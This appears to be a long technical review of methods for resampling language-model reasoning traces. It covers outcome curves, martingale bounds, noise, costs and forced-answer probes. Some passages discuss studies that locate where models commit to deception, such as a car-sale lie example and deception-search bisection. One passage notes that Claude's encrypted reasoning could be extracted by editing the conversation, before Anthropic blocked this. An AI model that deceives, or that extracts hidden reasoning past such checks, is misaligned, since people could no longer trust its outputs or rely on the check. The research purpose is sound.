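Exact repeats are rare, so F counts as having appeared if the continuation contains a sentence whose cosine similarity to F is at least 0.8.

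One example comes from a trace about numbering the pages of a 488-page book, where the task is to find how many more 4s than 8s the printer needs. A plan to count the 4s in the units place makes a later sentence that starts counting them 39 percentage points more likely. Further on, the model calculates a difference of 89 and writes that this seems large, which makes several later checks 25 to 32 points more likely. The correct difference is 90. The model had missed one 4 in the units place, and the trace still ended in a wrong answer. A sentence can therefore clearly affect the text that follows without correcting the outcome.

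Some of the smaller effects in the paper may be due to chance. Suppose 100 runs keep a sentence and 50 count as replacing it. If the true rates are equal and near one-half, the measured rates will still differ by 17 points or more about one time in twenty. The paper's examples include effects of 6, 11 and 16 points. A trace of 144 sentences also has more than 10,000 pairs of sentences, which gives chance differences many opportunities to appear.

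These scores also combine direct and indirect influence. If a doubt leads to a check, and the check leads to a correction, the doubt gets a positive score for the correction even if the model did not directly use the doubt when writing the correction.

### Two checks from inside the model

Resampling uses only the text a model produces. To see whether the model's internal workings are consistent with the resampling results, Bogdan and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. The 14-billion-parameter model has 1,920 attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the earlier text.

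For each attention head, the team averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread this attention fairly evenly, while others concentrated it on a few sentences. The team calls the most concentrated ones receiver heads. These heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and little to calculations. This fits the resampling results for plans and calculations, but not for self-checking, which had fairly low counterfactual importance.

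The other check, attention suppression, blocks every head in every layer from attending to a chosen sentence and measures how much the model's token probabilities change in each later sentence. Because the later text stays the same, this check is better suited to finding direct links. In the base-16 trace, it connects the doubt in sentence 12 to the discovery of the conflicting answers in sentence 43 and to the explanation about leading zeros in sentence 66. But models don't normally run with part of their text blocked, so their behaviour in that state may not be typical.

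The team compared both measures with the sentence-to-sentence scores from resampling, using Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two rankings agree:

| Internal measure | Compared with, from resampling | Mean correlation | Traces with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | A sentence's average effect on later sentences | 0.22 | 18 of 20 |
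| Attention suppression, all pairs | The effect of one sentence on another | 0.20 | 19 of 20 |
| Attention suppression, pairs under five sentences apart | The effect of one sentence on another | 0.34 | Not given |

The agreement is unlikely to be pure chance, because the correlation is positive in nearly every trace, but it is weak. Squaring the correlations shows that one ranking accounts for only about 4% to 12% of the variation in the other, so nobody could use attention to pick out the sentences that resampling would rank highest. Noise hides some of the agreement. If half of the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. Position, however, could make the agreement look stronger than it is. Nearby sentences probably affect each other more by any measure, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's place in the trace affects how much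 attention it receives.

In a talk in March 2026, Macar and colleagues said that resampling and the internal methods converge on the same sentences. That claim is too strong for correlations of this size. The correlations also concern effects on later text, so they don't directly test whether a sentence changed the final answer.

Disabling the receiver heads gave slightly better evidence that they matter. The model normally solved 64% of a set of 32 problems. It solved 28% with 512 receiver heads switched off, and 37% with 512 other heads switched off. But producing this difference required disabling more than a quarter of the model's heads, and with 256 heads off, the results for the two groups were too close to tell apart.

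Resampling remains the more direct measure, but it takes so much compute that researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues estimate how much each part of a trace contributes to the model's probability of writing the later parts. The number of passes through the model grows linearly with the number of parts. Their method explains why the model wrote the given text but, unlike resampling, doesn't show where else the reasoning could have gone.

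## What shape would the curve have by probability alone?

The outcome curve for the base-16 problem fell, jumped, and settled only much later. Some features of outcome curves follow from the laws of probability alone and would appear with any model and any task, so such a curve is not purely a record of the model making up its mind. These features belong to the true curve p(k), and estimating it from a limited number of continuations adds noise.

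### The average next value

Every continuation from a prefix of k sentences begins with some next sentence s. The probability of the outcome is therefore an average over the possible next sentences, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

p(k) = Σ_s P(s | prefix k) × p(k+1 after s)

The right-hand side is the curve's average value one sentence later, so that average equals the current value. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026), a paper on how language models generate text, compares a martingale to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings.

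In the car example, the value after sentence 2 is equally likely to be 70% or 10%. The average is 40%, the same as the value before sentence 2. After form A, the curve goes to 100% in seven runs out of ten and to 0% in the other three, which averages 70%.

In *BRIAR*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the property for reasoning traces and use it to decide where to spend samples when training a model. The proof does not depend on how well the model reasons. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the curve for a correct answer has no average drift even if the model tends to abandon correct answers as it reasons, because p(k) already accounts for that tendency. A flat curve is therefore not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

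The data from Zhou and colleagues also allow a rough check. The team chose 379 points at which a small model had a correct answer, without regard to how the trace ended, and drew four continuations from each. A randomly sampled base trace is one more draw from its own prefix, so base traces and continuations should end correctly about equally often. In the data, 367 of the 379 base traces (96.8%) ended correctly, as did 96.4% of the continuations.

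### A fixed amount of movement

The martingale property also fixes how much the curve moves in total, if movement is measured by squaring each step. Let d be the step from p(k) to p(k+1). Squaring p(k+1) = p(k) + d gives

p(k+1)² = p(k)² + 2 × p(k) × d + d²

The average of d is zero, so the middle term vanishes on average, and the average of d² equals the average rise in p² over that step. Adding up all the steps leaves only the two ends:

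expected sum of squared steps = average of p(m)² − p(0)²

If the outcome is fully fixed by the end, p(m) is either 0 or 1, so p(m)² equals p(m). By the martingale property, the average of p(m) is p(0). The expected sum of the squared changes in p is therefore p(0) − p(0)², or p(0) × (1 − p(0)).

For the car example this gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The four kinds of run agree with it:

| Sentence 2 | Ending | Share of all runs | Squared step at sentence 2 | Squared step at sentence 3 | Total |
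|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | Lie | 35% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Form A | Honest | 15% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Form B | Lie | 5% | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Form B | Honest | 45% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average over all runs | | | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

A single trace can have a much larger or smaller total than 0.24. Only the average is fixed.

Economists use the same identity to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that a rational person's expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p × (1 − p). In a dataset of more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, beliefs moved about 20% more than they should have.

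Unlike a person's stated beliefs, which can be irrational, p(k) is an actual probability and satisfies the identity whatever the model does. So if measured curves from randomly sampled traces move clearly more than p(0) × (1 − p(0)) on average, the excess must come from noise or from a mismatch in how the researchers sampled the text.

Some studies of language models test stated beliefs. *Martingale Score* (2025) checks whether a model's changes of belief can be predicted from its earlier beliefs, and treats this predictability as a sign of entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both that score and the excess-movement test to beliefs inferred from models' reasoning and actions, and finds no entrenchment. These beliefs can violate the martingale property, so results about them don't carry over to resampled outcomes.

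### What the fixed total allows

Every curve that runs all the way to the outcome ends at 0 or 1, so reaching certainty is not a finding. A study can discover how the movement is spread along the trace. A curve that stops where the reasoning ends, just before the answer or action, may finish between 0 and 1, and the expected total is then smaller by the average remaining uncertainty.

If the outcome starts at 50%, the expected total of the squared changes is 0.25. One sentence could account for all of it by moving the probability 50 points up or down. If the movement were spread evenly over a trace of 144 sentences, a typical step would be about 4 points. Steps of exactly one point, up or down with equal chance, would take 2,500 sentences on average to reach 0% or 100%. Many of these small steps cancel out, so the curve wanders and its movements add up to far more than the 50 points between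 start and finish.

Large steps must be rare. A step of 30 points adds 0.09 to the sum of squared steps, and that sum averages at most 0.25, so randomly sampled traces can average at most 2.8 such steps. An individual trace can have more, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that when a curve starts at 50%, there is less than a 5% chance that its squared steps add up to more than about 2.07, which is equivalent to 23 steps of 30 points.

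Cutting a trace more finely, such as at every token instead of every sentence, divides the same expected total among more steps.

The same reasoning applies from any prefix onward, with the value there as the new starting point, so it limits how often a settled outcome can become unsettled. Suppose that 98% of continuations from some prefix reach the outcome. Among the continuations where the curve later falls to 50% or lower, at least half will miss the outcome. Only 2% of all continuations from the prefix miss it, so the curve can fall that far in at most 4% of them.

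Rises and falls can differ in frequency even when the average drift is zero. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe on one of the remaining days. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, and these many small rises balance the rare, large fall to zero that a gaffe would cause.

A model solving a maths problem could behave similarly. Suppose the solution takes 100 sentences, and each has a 0.7% chance of introducing an error that makes the final answer wrong. About half of all traces end correctly, and their curves climb smoothly from 50% to 100%, by less than one point per sentence. In the other half, the curve climbs in the same way until the error and then drops immediately to zero. Although the same process produces both kinds of trace, a researcher who looked only at the correct ones would conclude that outcomes settle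 gradually, while one who looked only at the incorrect ones would conclude that they settle suddenly.

### Traces chosen by how they ended

A researcher studying deception will naturally collect traces that end in a lie. The curves of these traces must rise on average because they all end at 100%, and they also rise on average along the way.

Take 1,000 runs of the car example. Of the 400 that end in a lie, 350 contain form A and 50 contain form B. After sentence 2, the average value of the curve among these 400 is

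(350 × 70% + 50 × 10%) / 400 = 62.5%

At sentence 2, the average falls from 40% to 25% among the 600 honest runs and rises to 62.5% among the other 400. Across all 1,000 runs, it stays at 40%.

The general formula takes one more step. If the curve is now at p, a next sentence that takes it to v leads to the outcome in a fraction v of runs. Among the runs that reach the outcome, that sentence is therefore v/p times as common as it is among all runs. Weighting each v by v/p gives

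average next value among runs that reach the outcome = (average of v²) / p = p + (variance of v) / p

The variance is the average squared distance of v from p. At sentence 2 it is 0.09, and 0.40 + 0.09/0.40 = 0.625, which matches the count.

A variance can't be negative, so the average curve of the selected traces can never fall. A model that decided whether to lie entirely by a series of coin flips would produce the same pattern, so the curve's rise isn't a sign that the model was growing more determined to lie.

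The average of the selected curves still shows where the movement happens. In the car example, the average rises 22.5 points at sentence 2, which is 37.5% of its 60-point rise from 40% to 100%. Sentence 2 also accounts for 37.5% of the squared movement (0.09 of 0.24). The two shares always match if the outcome is fixed by the end.

Selection can also occur even when no trace is discarded. Du and colleagues track the chance of reaching the base trace's final answer, so the outcome varies between traces and every curve ends at 100%. If the car example is scored this way, the average curve across all runs starts at 52%, stays there after sentence 1, rises to 70% after sentence 2 and reaches 100% after sentence 3. We should therefore expect more upward than downward movement in such data.

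In real traces, selection can strongly change the value at a single cut. Of the 379 points that Zhou and colleagues studied, 12 came from base traces that ended incorrectly. New continuations from those 12 points kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the other points. The two groups would have scored about the same if every point had carried the same small risk. Instead, the risk was concentrated in a few problems, and selecting traces that ended incorrectly picked out those problems.

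Choosing the cut with hindsight causes a similar bias. In the car example, the curves average 40% at every fixed cut, but their highest points average 68.5%. The martingale property holds at cuts a researcher could choose by reading only the text so far. It can fail at "the last doubt before the answer", because knowing that a doubt is the last one requires knowing what comes after it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, face the same problem when training models that control robots. They decide which actions in a failed attempt to penalise after watching the whole attempt, and show that such hindsight can bias otherwise unbiased averages.

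### When the base trace and the continuations don't match

The martingale property holds only if the model draws the next sentence of the base trace with the same probabilities it uses in the continuations. A greedy base trace, in which the software always takes the most likely token, breaks this condition.

Suppose form A in the car example had a 60% chance and form B a 40% chance, with a single token deciding between them. The chance of a lie before sentence 2 would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%. A greedy trace always takes form A, so its curve rises from 46% to 70%. If one token also decides sentence 3, the greedy trace always lies, because that is the likelier option, and its curve rises to 100%. Randomly sampled traces, by contrast, average 46% at every cut. The greedy curve could also drift down, if the likelier wording at some point led to fewer lies.

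Bigelow and colleagues (2024) and *Reasoning Pattern Matters* both used greedy base traces, and the latter sampled its continuations at a temperature of 0.7. This doesn't affect their comparisons between candidate tokens at the same position, because the continuations after each candidate use the same settings. An abrupt change along a greedy trace is still a real change in the odds. But the fixed total and the absence of drift no longer apply, so neither can serve as a baseline for judging the curve.

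Greedy traces also leave out large jumps caused by unlikely tokens. In the original car example, the largest step is the rare one from 10% to 100%, when a run with form B ends in a lie anyway, and a greedy trace would never include it. If only two tokens are possible at a position, the outcome's probability can't change by more than 50 percentage points there in a greedy trace, because the chosen token already had at least half of the probability.

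The curve for a random base trace can also drift if the continuations follow different rules from the trace, such as a different temperature or limit on length. Zhou and colleagues tried two sets of rules on the 12 traces that had ended incorrectly, resampling each from its first checkpoint with a correct answer. When the continuations had the same overall token limit as the base traces and had to answer on reaching it, 50.0% ended correctly. In an earlier run, the continuations got 4,096 additional tokens but didn't have to answer at the end. Only 16% ended correctly, mainly because 76% ran out of tokens without giving an answer.

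Giving every continuation the same number of extra tokens can make the curve rise steadily, because less work remains at later cuts and more continuations finish in time. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026), for example, allows 1,024 reasoning tokens after each cut, although the base traces could run to 16,384. To keep the martingale property, researchers need to sample the base trace at random, sample the continuations with the same settings, and count the prefix's tokens toward the limit.

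## How many continuations does a curve need, and what does it cost?

The rules about drift and total movement hold for the true curve, but researchers only have an estimate of it. With n continuations from a prefix where the true rate is p, the estimate has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

About two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true rate, and about 95% within two. A step in the curve is the difference between two estimates, each with its own error, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. The middle columns of this table apply when the true rate is near one-half, where the error is largest:

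| Continuations per cut | Standard error of one point | Standard error of a step | True rate that could still give a unanimous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.7 points | 25.0 points | 69% |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 10.0 points | 94% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | 97% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points | 98.5% |

Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

The last column is needed because the formula gives an error of zero when all continuations agree. If the true rate were 94%, all 50 continuations would still reach the outcome about one time in twenty. Likewise, 100 unanimous continuations at a single cut can't establish that an outcome is more than 98% certain, though unanimity at many cuts in a row is much better evidence.

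Token-level studies get slightly more precision from each continuation, because they draw a fixed number after every candidate token and know the tokens' probabilities exactly. In the earlier example, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% lead to answer A in 90% and 20% of runs. With 30 continuations after each token, the probability-weighted average has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. Sixty continuations drawn from just before the token would give 6.3 points, because the number that took each token would also vary by chance.

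### Noise looks like movement

If one point on the curve is too high by chance, the curve appears to rise before it and fall after it. These errors cancel in the average curve, but squaring the steps makes both errors positive. The expected squared step is therefore the true squared step plus the error variances of its two endpoints.

With 100 continuations and a rate near one-half, each error variance is 0.0025, so noise adds 0.005 to every squared step. Over 144 sentences, that comes to 0.72. The true squared movement averages at most 0.25, by the identity for p(0) × (1 − p(0)), so about three-quarters of the measured movement would be noise. With 50 continuations the noise would total 1.44. Reducing it to a tenth of the true movement would take almost 2,900 continuations per cut. (The noise is smaller for a curve that spends most of its length near 0% or 100%.)

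Studying more traces doesn't remove this excess, since every trace adds its own. A researcher can correct for it by splitting the continuations at each cut in half, measuring each step separately with each half, and multiplying the two measurements instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product is correct on average.

### The largest jump is overstated

If the true curve stays at 50% for all 144 sentences, the largest measured rise will typically be about 19 points with 100 continuations per cut and about 26 points with 50. A researcher who reported the largest rise in each trace as a turning point would therefore find one in every trace, even where the true curve is flat.

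A high threshold removes most of these false alarms. Merrill and Srivastava sample 50 continuations per prefix and count only jumps of more than 30 points, which is three standard errors. On a flat curve at 50%, noise would produce a rise that large at about one boundary in a thousand.

But the measured sizes of the jumps that pass are still too large on average. A true step of 25 points would pass about three times in ten, and when it passed it would measure about 36 points. This probably affects many of the jumps in their data, because smaller steps are far more common than large ones. About two-thirds of the measured changes above 10 points were below 20. As with cliff tokens, measuring the jump again with fresh continuations corrects this.

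Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether 50 continuations were enough. They drew 100 continuations from every sentence boundary of 100 short traces, then compared random subsets of 10, 25 and 50 with the full 100. The average error was 10.3 points with 10 continuations, 5.8 with 25 and 3.3 with 50. Where the full set showed a jump of at least 30 points, the jump appeared in the subsets within one sentence of the same place 74%, 88% and 94% of the time, respectively.

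The results for 50 continuations are too favourable, because each subset made up half of the data it was compared with. Correcting for the overlap raises the average errors to about 10.9, 6.7 and 4.7 points. These errors shrink with the square root of the number of continuations, as expected. So 50 continuations are enough to find most large jumps, but not to measure them precisely.

### Borrowing from neighbouring cuts

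When a curve changes slowly, its values at neighbouring cuts are almost the same, so the continuations from those cuts can be combined. *Forking Fast* (August 2026) develops this idea. Silico, an autonomous research agent from the company Goodfire, carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction.

Bigelow and colleagues treated the curves with 200 continuations per candidate token as their standard of accuracy. They made these curves for Llama and the reasoning model, each with 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from tinyMMLU, a small version of a general knowledge test. The curves took 1.77 billion tokens, or about 9 million per question for each model. For two questions, they used up to 1,000 continuations.

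To check that the jitter in curves from smaller samples was sampling error, they split the 1,000 continuations into separate batches and compared the resulting curves. The disagreement between batches shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, and was within 2% of what sampling error alone would produce. This result is expected whenever the continuations are independent, so it confirms that the sampling worked properly but reveals little about the models. The more informative finding is that the curves become smooth between forks, since a model's true curve could in principle have jumped at every token.

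The smoothing method has three steps:

1. An algorithm looks for change points in the answer counts and divides the trace into segments there.
2. Within each segment, the method averages the counts from nearby cuts, giving closer ones more weight. It never averages across a change point, which would turn a sudden jump into a slope.
3. It chooses its settings by cross-validation. For example, it fits the curve to 16 of 20 continuations per candidate and checks how well the result predicts the other four, repeating this for each group of four.

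Bigelow and colleagues express the benefit as a multiplier, the number of raw continuations that one smoothed continuation is worth:

| Continuations per candidate token | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | Reasoning model, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With smoothing, five continuations at every token were therefore about as accurate as 110 without it. Smoothing helps less as the number of continuations per token grows, because there is less noise to remove. Cutting at every token gives a higher multiplier than cutting at every fourth token, but takes four times as much compute. With the same total compute, the two choices worked about equally well after smoothing.

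Near forks, the spacing between cuts matters more. The researchers measured the error within 10 tokens of each fork as the share of probability assigned to the wrong answers. With 30 continuations, the error was 6.7% when they cut at every fourth token, 9.4% at every eighth and 15.9% at every sixteenth. Spacing wider than 16 tokens hardly increased the error, because the curve had already missed the fork at 16.

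Smoothing also doesn't help with the largest changes, where researchers need it most. It improved the estimates around forks when changes as small as 10 points counted as forks, but gave no benefit for the 35 questions with a change above 15 points. For the 21 questions with a change above 20 points, the smoothed curve was slightly worse than the raw one. This is likely because the algorithm sometimes places a large change one or two tokens away from its true position. Every cut in between then gets a value from the wrong side of the jump, and that error can be bigger than the noise. The paper's summary mentions a roughly fourfold saving without loss of accuracy at forks, but that can hold only for moderate forks.

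The method doesn't give reliable error bars either. Its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48–64% of the time on the questions used for development, so Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the smoothed curve without them. They tested only short answers, with limits of 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model. Smoothing is therefore a good way to find a curve's general shape with little compute, but the large jumps it finds still need fresh continuations on both sides of each one.

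### Searching for the jump

Another way to save tokens is to measure only a few points and use the results to decide where to cut next. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes one such method, pivotal token search. It starts with a complete response and estimates the chance of a correct answer at both ends. If the two estimates differ by less than a chosen threshold, the search stops. Otherwise it splits the response in half and repeats the test on each half, until only single tokens remain. A token that changes the chance of success by at least the threshold is pivotal. Microsoft used the search to produce training data that taught Phi-4 to prefer tokens that raised the chance of success over alternatives that lowered it.

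Finding one pivotal token in a response of 1,000 tokens takes about a dozen estimates instead of 1,000. Microsoft used only questions that the model answered correctly 20–80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in responses to very easy or very hard questions.

The search always finds every pivotal token if the curve only rises or only falls, because the change across any stretch of text is then at least as large as the biggest jump inside it. The search therefore never discards a stretch that contains a pivotal token. But if a stretch starts at 50%, jumps to 90%, and later drops back to 50%, its two ends are equal, so the search stops and misses both jumps.

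This is common, because a curve with no average drift that can rise at some point must also be able to fall there. The report's illustration includes both a rise and a fall. GPT-4o began a maths problem with a 31% chance of success. The word "negative" made success likely, and a later, improbable token put it at risk again. Microsoft drew 529 completions after every token for the illustration, so the curve doesn't depend on the search.

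The report also states that the search finds only pivotal tokens, but that claim assumes the probabilities are exact. With 50 continuations per estimate, a gap of 20 percentage points is only two standard errors, so some of the tokens the search finds would be false alarms.

Merrill and Srivastava search at the level of sentences. They bisect a trace that ended in deception to look for the earliest prefix from which more than half of the continuations are deceptive. They test the middle of the trace, continue in the earlier half if the deception rate is above 50% and in the later half if it isn't, and repeat. Then, eight times, they find the two neighbouring tested prefixes with the largest rise in the deception rate between them and test the midpoint. Bisecting a trace of about 60 sentences takes around six tests, so the total is about 14, which matches the average of 14 to 15 prefixes per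 trace in their data.

Bisection can miss the earliest crossing if the curve goes up and down. Suppose a trace has 64 sentences and this true curve:

| Sentences | Chance of deception |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | 40% |
| 10–24 | 80% |
| 25–49 | 20% |
| 50–64 | 100% |

The search tests sentence 32, finds 20%, and moves to the later half. It then tests sentences 48, 56, 52, 50 and 49, and reports sentence 50. It misses the curve's first crossing of 50%, at sentence 10, because it tests nothing before sentence 32. The refinement, which looks for the largest rise, doesn't help because the curve is lower at sentence 32 than at the start.

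Noise can also misdirect the search. If the true rate of deceptive endings at the midpoint is 45%, a sample of 50 continuations will have a deceptive majority about one time in five. The search then continues in the wrong half and has no step for going back.

An adaptive search is therefore good at finding a large jump, but it can't show that the jump was the only one or the first. It also can't measure how the total movement is divided between large and small steps, because it leaves most of the curve unmeasured.

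### Tokens per trace

The number of generated tokens is the number of cuts times the continuations per cut times the average continuation length. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 4,208 tokens. A continuation from the start is about as long as the whole trace and one from near the end is very short, so the average is about 2,100 tokens. With their 14,400 continuations, that comes to roughly 30 million tokens per trace.

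| Study | Where it cuts | Continuations | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues, 2024 | Every token | 30 per candidate token | About 1 million |
| Bigelow and colleagues, 2026 | Every token or sentence | 200 per candidate token | About 9 million |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Every sentence | 100 per cut | About 30 million |
| Merrill and Srivastava | 14 to 15 chosen sentences | 50 per cut | About 0.9 million |

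The 2024 study resampled from every token, but it cost only about $2 per trace and $500 in total because GPT-3.5's answers were so short. The researchers still named cost as a limitation. At the same price per token, one of the 144-sentence traces would cost about $60.

The adaptive search accounts for only part of Merrill and Srivastava's low figure. Their traces averaged between 43 and 70 sentences, depending on the model, so testing only 14 or 15 of them reduced the work by a factor of about four. The rest of the difference from *Thought Anchors* comes from half as many continuations and shorter text. Even so, the full set of 100,000 traces took 91.5 billion tokens and used about 24 GPUs for six weeks, or around 15 minutes of one GPU's time per trace.

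The search saves more on longer traces, because doubling the length adds only one test to the bisection. On a 144-sentence trace, it would need about 16 cuts. With 100 continuations at each cut, it would use a little over 3 million tokens instead of 30 million.

Without a search, the number of tokens needed grows with the square of the trace's length, since a longer trace has more cuts and longer continuations. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request. Resampling at every sentence of a trace ten times as long as those in *Thought Anchors* would take about 3 billion tokens.

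The sampling settings make a smaller difference. In a test by Merrill and Srivastava, continuations from about halfway through a trace averaged 381 tokens at one of the least random settings and 558 at the most random. (Their main text gives the temperature for the whole dataset as 0.7, but their appendix gives 0.5, so it's unclear which one their curves describe.)

### Which models can outsiders resample?

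To resample a trace, a researcher must be able to read it, cut it and make the model continue from the cut. Token-level analysis also requires the probabilities of the candidate tokens. The commercial interface for GPT-3.5 allowed all of this in 2024, but the interfaces for the leading reasoning models no longer do.

According to OpenAI's guide, written when GPT-5.5 was the current model, the company doesn't reveal the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary and an encrypted copy to send back with their next request, and they pay for the hidden tokens at the normal output rate. A summary can't replace the trace, because continuing from it would show what the model does after reading a summary, not what it would have done partway through its own reasoning.

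Anthropic also returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. Some of its models accept a prefill, which is the beginning of a reply, written by the customer, that the model continues. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the other models return an error when a request ends with a partial reply. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 among these. Fable 5.1 also accepts only the default temperature and top-p, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to different companies' models, so a researcher couldn't test whether a curve changes with the sampling settings with that model.

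Anthropic's interface now also returns an error if the conversation before Claude's reasoning has changed, unless the customer agrees to have the reasoning removed. *Preserved thinking* explains that customers could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing that conversation, and that competitors could then train their own models on the reasoning. The check applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For several other models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

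Outsiders can still resample these models between steps. On a long task, a model may reason, use a tool, read the result and reason again. A researcher can save the conversation after a tool result, with the encrypted reasoning unchanged, and request the next step many times. This gives an outcome curve with one point per step, but it can't show where within a step's reasoning the outcome changed.

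To cut inside the reasoning, most researchers use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without these restrictions. Most models in the studies above have 20 billion parameters or fewer, and it is uncertain how well their curves represent those of much stronger commercial models.

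## Does asking for the answer early give the same curve?

Resampling a 144-sentence trace takes about 30 million tokens because every continuation has to reason to the end. Making the model answer immediately at each of the 145 cuts takes only about 7,000 tokens for the whole curve, at 50 tokens per answer. Once trained, a probe, the small classifier that reads a model's activations, takes even less compute because it needs no new text.

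The three methods can give very different curves for the same trace. Yet papers that use these substitutes often describe their results just as resampling studies do, as the point where the model "commits" or "decides".

### What the substitutes measure

To force an answer, a researcher closes the reasoning at the cut, adds an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and lets the model complete it. The result is the model's answer based only on the reasoning so far, whereas continuations show the answer it would reach with further reasoning.

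Zhou and colleagues distinguish c(k), the chance that a forced answer after step k is correct, from p(k), the chance that a continuation from there ends correctly. Two traces can both have p(k) = 50% while c(k) is 75% in one and 25% in the other. Stopping after step k would then raise accuracy by 25 points in the first trace and lower it by 25 in the second.

The outcome curve p(k) has no average drift, and its squared steps have a fixed expected total, but neither constraint applies to c(k). In a long multiplication, p(k) can be near 100% from the start, while c(k) stays near zero until the sums are done and then rises sharply. The two curves have to meet only at the end of the trace, when no work remains.

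A forced answer also depends on how the researcher asks for it. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) used two wordings to request answers from the same prefixes, with two models and three sets of maths problems. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% in the final third. Both wordings were right about equally often, so the disagreement doesn't come from one bad prompt. Many early answers are probably guesses that the model makes only because it is forced to answer.

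A probe trained on many traces to predict the final answer from a prefix can in principle come closer to the outcome curve than a forced answer does. Each trace's final answer is one random draw from the possible continuations of its prefix, so the best possible probe would output p(k).

Real probes fall short of this, and the usual check, calibration, doesn't show by how much. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. But half of those prefixes could have a true rate of 100% and the other half 60%, so the probe would be off by 20 percentage points on every one. Resampling from a few of the prefixes would reveal these errors.

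*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) describes two more ways that probe results can mislead. It studies a model that has to decide whether to speak in a group conversation or stay silent. The right moments to speak are rare, so a probe can score well by always predicting silence. And a probe that reads activations near the end of the reasoning may only be detecting a decision the model has already written down.

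### Early tests with forced answers

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is already guaranteed. They sampled 100 chains of reasoning per question from a 175-billion-parameter model. If an answer forced partway through a chain matched the final one, they counted the remaining text as post-hoc.

Their summary score is the area above the curve of matching answers. It is zero if the forced answer matches the final answer from the start, and it grows the longer the two differ. It ranged from 0.02 on easy science questions to 0.44 on algebra problems. The second-highest score, 0.26, came from a set of logic questions on which reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so reasoning can change many of a model's answers without improving accuracy much.

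The same paper contains a test closer to resampling, in which the researchers inserted a mistake into a chain and let the model write the rest. This test ranked the eight sets of questions in nearly the same order as forced answers did. The agreement is reassuring, but the chains were so short that the model had little work left to do after most cuts. The two methods could diverge much more on long traces.

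In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced newer models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, averaged over multiple-choice questions, maths, search queries and choices of tools. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

The title's claim is stronger than these numbers can support. A forced answer shows only the model's top choice, so it is the same whether that choice has a probability of 40% or 99%. If 70% of continuations from the prompt end in B and the forced answer is B throughout, most traces will show no change even though the outcome was open at the start. The 760 tokens are also easy to misread, because by definition no answer changes after the last change, and nobody can tell which change is the last until the trace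 is finished.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues make the strongest case that answers arrive suddenly. They cut traces from three open-weight models after every sentence and forced an answer each time. They recorded the model's confidence as well as its answer, measuring confidence as the probability of the model's top choice for the answer's first token. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary.

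In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 problem set, the largest rise in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly close to its starting or final level. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. It often came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens for gemma-4-26B-A4B and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

Every trace has a largest rise, even if its curve is nearly flat, so finding a boundary is not evidence of a sudden rise. The median ratio of 4.6 is good evidence of one in these traces, because the ratio would be close to 1 if confidence climbed in many similar steps. But a single sentence may not account for all of the increase, since a rise of 46 points could come with four others of 10 points each.

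Scalena and colleagues also kept only traces where the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 50 points. This makes sense for studying how useful reasoning works, and they acknowledge that it biases the sample. It guarantees a large rise in every curve and excludes questions the model got right from the start, which are common. Datta and colleagues found that the answer did not change in about half of their multiple-choice questions. The reported positions therefore apply to problems where reasoning clearly helped, rather than to traces in general.

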